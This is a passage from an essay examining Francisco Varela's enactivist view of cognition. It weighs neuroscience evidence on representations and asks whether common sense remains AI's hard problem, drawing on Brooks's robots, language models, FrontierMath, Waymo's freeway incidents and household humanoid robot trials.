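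Another study, which Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues published in 2002, the year after Varela died, came closer to readiness-for-action. Four people stared at a pattern of dots for seven seconds, and then the dots changed to reveal a three-dimensional shape. They pressed a button when they saw it and then described the state they had been in just beforehand. The team used these reports to sort the trials into groups such as steady readiness, fragmented readiness and unreadiness. Before the shape appeared, the frontal electrodes showed patterns of synchrony that differed with the reported readiness and stayed fairly stable for each person across recordings. People also responded faster when they had felt ready.

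Four people is a very small sample, and the measure has the same weaknesses as in the study of faces. The broader idea has held up better, as many laboratories have since found that brain activity just before a faint stimulus predicts whether a person will report it. The best-studied signal is the slower alpha rhythm, at about ten cycles a second. Several analyses suggest that it mainly affects how willing people are to say they saw something and has little effect on how well they see. This is still a kind of readiness, but a much narrower one than Varela's, which includes posture and mood.

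### Does the brain also use representations?

Varela concludes from all this that cognition consists of embodied action and not of representations (inner states that stand for things in the world and that the rest of the brain uses in their place). He had reached this view before most of the experiments. In *The Emergent Self*, he traces it to his work with Maturana in Santiago around 1970.

The experiments don't settle whether the brain relies on stored knowledge of the world. In 1961, Held himself explained adaptation to prisms with a model in which the brain stores combinations of motor commands and the sensations that followed them, and compares new sensations with the store. A store of this kind can explain the results that Varela cites, though Held later stopped using the model and never thought that the brain needed a clever inner interpreter.

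The same problem arises with the rabbit experiments. In a commentary printed with Skarda and Freeman's paper, the computer scientist John Barnden asked why the smell patterns should not be called symbols. Each learned smell produces its own typical pattern, he argued, and the rest of the brain may well manipulate those patterns by rules. He expected Skarda and Freeman to reply that the patterns vary with context, and answered that the brain could extract whatever part stays constant. Some part must stay constant, or the researchers could not have identified the smells from the patterns. He added that believers in symbols had never expected to find them so early in perception.

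The shifting maps are evidence against a fixed internal copy of each smell, but a representation can change over time. In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found that the pattern for a given smell in the smell cortex of mice changed so much in a month that the original pattern could barely be used to identify the smell. Daily exposure to the smell slowed this change, which they called representational drift. They kept looking for what lets the animal still recognise the smell.

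In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch also argue from evolution. They liken the idea that an inner picture matches the world to the idea that natural selection fits animals optimally to their surroundings. In their view, selection only weeds out what cannot survive and reproduce, so any workable arrangement can persist. They compare this to a man who buys a suit with his boss, his girlfriend and his money in mind. He ends up well dressed, but the suit is not the best possible choice for any of the three. This is a fair argument against expecting perfect inner copies but a poor one against representations in general, since a representation can be inexact.

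The evidence hardest for Varela to explain comes from animals that are not dealing with anything in front of them. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from many of these cells at once while rats searched for a drink in an open arena. Just before a rat set off for the spot where it remembered finding one, the cells often fired briefly in the order of the places along the route it was about to take. The cells were representing places the rat had not yet reached, even if, as Varela could say, the rat learned the route by running around the arena and the firing is part of getting ready to run.

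## Common sense as the hard problem for AI

In his first Bologna lecture, Varela used the history of AI as evidence that everyday skill is harder than it looks. On his account, researchers from 1950 to 1980 tried to match highly trained experts, but their attempts to translate languages automatically and build a general problem solver failed. They then turned to more modest tasks and found that a computational strategy was inadequate even for tasks that small insects perform.

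Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began the General Problem Solver, a computer program, in 1957. It compared the present state of a puzzle with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It solved logic problems and river-crossing puzzles, but only after a person had put each one into the right form. Machine translation was less successful. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found it slower and less accurate than human translation, and it lost most of its funding.

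Varela and colleagues had given the same account more cautiously in *The Embodied Mind*. They claimed only that insects do ordinary tasks "faster" than a program that manipulates symbols. They concluded that researchers had to swap the expert and the child in their ranking of difficulty, because a baby who picks up language from scattered everyday remarks shows the deeper intelligence.

AI's early successes are better evidence for the new ranking than this history, which isn't enough by itself because the attempts at expert tasks failed too. In 1961 James Slagle's program solved calculus problems about as well as a good first-year student, and in a 1979 trial another program, MYCIN, chose antibiotics for meningitis as well as specialists did. That same year, a robot cart at Stanford took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

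### Moravec, Dreyfus and Brooks

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had programmed the cart, drew the comparison himself in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution, because our ancestors had refined their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Varela makes the same argument in his lecture, without the figures.

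Moravec thought perception was an enormous computation that computers would manage once they were fast enough. He estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled this up to the whole brain, and expected machines of that power within a few decades. Varela thought computation was the wrong approach. The evolutionary argument doesn't settle which of them was right, because it concerns only which skills are hard.

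Even there it has exceptions. Language is recent in evolutionary terms, yet programmers could automate calculus before they could automate translation. Computers could later translate well long before any robot could make a bed.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, Hubert Dreyfus (1992) reviewed the first decade of AI research, including the work on translation and problem solving, and argued that its failures had a common cause in its method. Any rule applies only in some situations, so a program needs a second rule for when to apply the first, a third for when to apply the second, and so on. People avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation, and their skills and needs make some things in it stand out. For example, a person at lunch doesn't have to work out that the colour of the waiter's shoes is irrelevant.

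Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built machines that had no planner. His first robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control.

1. The bottom layer kept the robot away from things. Each sonar echo counted as a push away from whatever had caused it, stronger the closer it was, and the robot moved in the direction of the combined push. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room and scurried off when someone came near.
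2. The middle layer chose a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, so the robot wandered about without bumping into anything.
3. The top layer looked for a distant spot and steered towards it. It overrode the random headings, but the bottom layer went on avoiding obstacles.

Allen had no map of the room and no plan. A robot that plans its whole route in advance has to stop and replan when somebody steps in front of it, whereas Allen went round them. Brooks said his work resembled research inspired by Heidegger but came purely from engineering, which makes it useful independent support for Varela. Steels and Brooks printed Brooks's paper "Intelligence Without Reason" directly after Varela's chapter.

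However, Brooks had fixed by hand which layer could override which. Allen's changes of behaviour therefore came from its designer's decisions, whereas Varela requires them to come from the system's own history. The approach also stalled. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) report that Brooks later conceded the robots still fell short of insects and wondered whether everyone had missed something about living systems.

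### Three claims in one

Varela's claim that common sense is the hard problem for AI could mean three things. The first is that everyday coping is harder for machines than expert reasoning, whatever method their builders use. The second is that symbolic rules can't produce common sense, although some other kind of program might. The third is that common sense requires an autonomous, living body, so no ordinary computer could have it. Moravec accepted only the first claim, while Dreyfus and Brooks also rejected symbolic rules.

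Varela clearly held the views about difficulty and rules, but he was less definite about the living body. In his chapter of *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the choice of a fitting stance a central question for designing autonomous robots too, and says it will be interesting to see whether similar solutions apply. In *Patterns of Life*, he describes building artificial creatures as a way to prove or disprove claims about life, and says AI does the same for cognitive science. Since he accepted machines as evidence, the machines of 2026 are a fair test of his view.

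### Mathematics, cars and bedsheets

Expert reasoning has turned out to be achievable for AI. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and its top level, Tier 4, is meant to challenge research mathematicians. The best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for the model of the same name. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that the benchmark's makers had declared Tier 4 saturated.

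In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them. No human had solved any of these problems, so the low score doesn't show that the model is worse than human experts.

Machines have practised driving more than any other everyday skill. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its robotaxis had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found that they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

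Yet on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, and had made corrections before resuming them.

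These failures fit Varela's account fairly well. The cars drive competently while the usual rules of the road apply, and go wrong when a driver has to notice that those rules no longer do. But a child running into the street is also a breakdown, and Waymo couldn't have such a good safety record if its cars handled breakdowns badly in general. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake. And the cars can draw on some human common sense, because remote staff can step in when a vehicle gets into difficulty.

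Housework gives Varela better support. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had not been in before. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that a robot in a model apartment in Wuhan fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. By October, a San Francisco company was offering humanoid robots as a cleaning service, according to Frandino (2026) in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*.

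A healthy adult would make nearly all of those beds and solve none of the Tier 4 problems. On this comparison, Moravec and Varela's ranking has held up, but their explanation for it is less secure. Figure's robots completed only 9 per cent of trials when the company left out its data on human behaviour, so a shortage of examples may account for much of the difficulty. People have written down a great deal of mathematics but not what their hands do with a fitted sheet. Movement itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) names laundry as the real test.

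In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A program can attempt a checkable problem millions of times and learn from every result, which helps to explain the progress in mathematics. This division differs from Varela's between the abstract and the concrete, since deciding which research question is worth five years of work is abstract but has no verifiable answer, while driving is concrete and its crashes are easy to count. If the chasm they describe is the main one, common sense is hard for machines mostly because people can seldom say exactly what would count as getting it right. Varela might have welcomed part of this explanation, since there is no verifiably correct remark to make at lunch, but it gives the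 body no special role.

### Common sense without hand-written rules

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense. It employed people to enter facts and rules, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. They entered millions over the following decades, but Cyc never came close to general common sense.

Language models learned much of common sense without anyone writing the rules. During training, a network of simple units predicts the next word in a huge body of text, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Hector Levesque and colleagues designed a standard test in 2012 to require common sense. Test-takers have to say what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". By about 2020, language models answered roughly nine in ten such questions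 correctly.

*The Embodied Mind* describes an early relative of these systems called NetTalk, a network trained by backpropagation on a few pages of English, which could then read new text aloud in a "deficient but comprehensible" way. Varela and his co-authors thought such networks were a clear advance on symbols and rules, and compared this kind of learning to imitating an instructor. The success of language models confirms their judgement, and imitation has gone further than they anticipated. But a child still learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a model needs.

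A language model runs on a digital computer, which follows rules at every step, as a computationalist can point out. But these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for manipulating symbols that stand for trophies or suitcases. Models do reason with symbols when they write a proof, and they learned to do this on top of a skill with language that nobody had programmed. Varela similarly described human deliberation as a late addition to practised skill. So he was largely right about hand-written rules, but wrong if he meant that computation could not produce common sense.

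A system with verbal common sense may still fail when it has to act. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player must work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up used for every company's model, and almost 100 per cent with a custom adapter. Either result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system trained on text can only continue familiar patterns, although the gap between them shows that the software around a model makes a large difference. The games also take place on a grid, so they don't test whether a system can handle physical conditions such as a slippery surface.

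Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) puts language models in control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. In Varela's terms, the models have to turn know-how into know-what and back again, which a person learning to load a dishwasher doesn't have to do.

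### Does common sense need a living body?

Many enactivists would say that all this misses the point, because a language model has nothing at stake. When Varela's stroller finds his pocket empty, he stands to lose his money and papers. A model can advise him to go back to the shop, but it learned this from the writing of people who had lost wallets, and it doesn't live in any of the microworlds they describe.

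Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, develop this into a criticism of current AI. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They ask of each kind of system whether it evaluates its own behaviour as it goes along and where its standard of success comes from. A network trained on labelled examples does not evaluate its own behaviour, and its standard comes from the people who wrote the labels. A control system continually measures its distance from a target, but an engineer chose the target. Reinforcement learning comes closest to the enactive ideal, because the program gathers its own experience and evaluates a whole course of action by its results, although someone else still defines the reward.

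Rafiee and Sutton group language models with systems trained on labelled examples, describing them as imitating human writing and unable to evaluate their own output without outside help. That description fits earlier models better. OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among the main ingredients of GPT-6 Astra, so by the paper's standard such models have moved towards the enactive end, though OpenAI still decides what to reward.

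The paper also uses an argument about traffic lights from Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson. A system that has watched enough video can predict that red follows yellow. If the light breaks, the system has no other knowledge to use, because it never learned how anyone could change the sequence. An enactive system could investigate and intervene. This is a claim about ability that can be tested on machines. The Waymo cars in the construction closure support it, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against it.

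The argument about stakes is different because no test result could refute it. Even if a household robot one day coped with every home it entered, an enactivist could still say that it lacks real common sense because nothing matters to it. The question would then be what kind of thing machines are. That may be a good question, but Varela's was about what machines can do. He defined common sense by what it achieves, a fitting stance in a new situation, and cited the failures of early AI as evidence that it is hard.

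Rafiee and Sutton, following Dreyfus, suggest that an agent's needs determine which of the countless similarities between situations are relevant. If they are right, a system without needs of its own should keep misjudging what matters when circumstances are new enough, however much data it has. The evidence for this prediction is mixed so far. Machines have become much better at judging relevance without acquiring any needs, but they still make mistakes that even a tired person would avoid.

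It's also unclear what it means to have needs. The standard enactivist example is a single cell that senses glucose and swims towards it. Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, points out that, formally, this cell is not very different from a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile. All three use feedback to adjust what they do. Enactivists answer that a user sets the thermostat and a programmer chooses the missile's target, while the cell pursues its own continued existence. Its chemical processes produce one another and the membrane around them, and the cell exists only as long as they continue.

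That physical difference is real, but Cummins's account makes it a weaker basis for argument. Following Varela's work of the 1970s, he treats purpose as something observers ascribe to the cell to make sense of it. The cell itself contains only chemistry, without goals. If the purpose lies in our description, a critic can ask why we shouldn't describe a robot the same way.

*The Embodied Mind* makes the boundary even less clear. It describes Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple cells placed in a random mixture of 0s and 1s. Each cell was either on or off and changed according to the state of its neighbours. Under one rule, a single disturbance shifted the whole ring into a new stable pattern and a second disturbance in the same place shifted it back, so only an odd number of disturbances made a lasting difference. Nobody had programmed the ring to detect odd numbers, and the book concludes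 that it brought forth a minimal world of significance through its own organisation. The book calls Bittorio autonomous but denies that it experienced anything.

Bittorio, the computer simulation in *The Embodied Mind*, had no metabolism and nothing at stake. The book contrasts autonomous systems with digital computers because a designer assigns the meaning of whatever is typed into a computer. Nobody assigned meanings to the patterns inside a language model, which formed during training. An enactivist who wants to exclude language models therefore has to require more than the book did, usually self-maintenance. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence as candidates. Robot vacuum cleaners have returned to their chargers on their own for twenty years, but this has not made them better at deciding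 what to do about unexpected objects on the floor.
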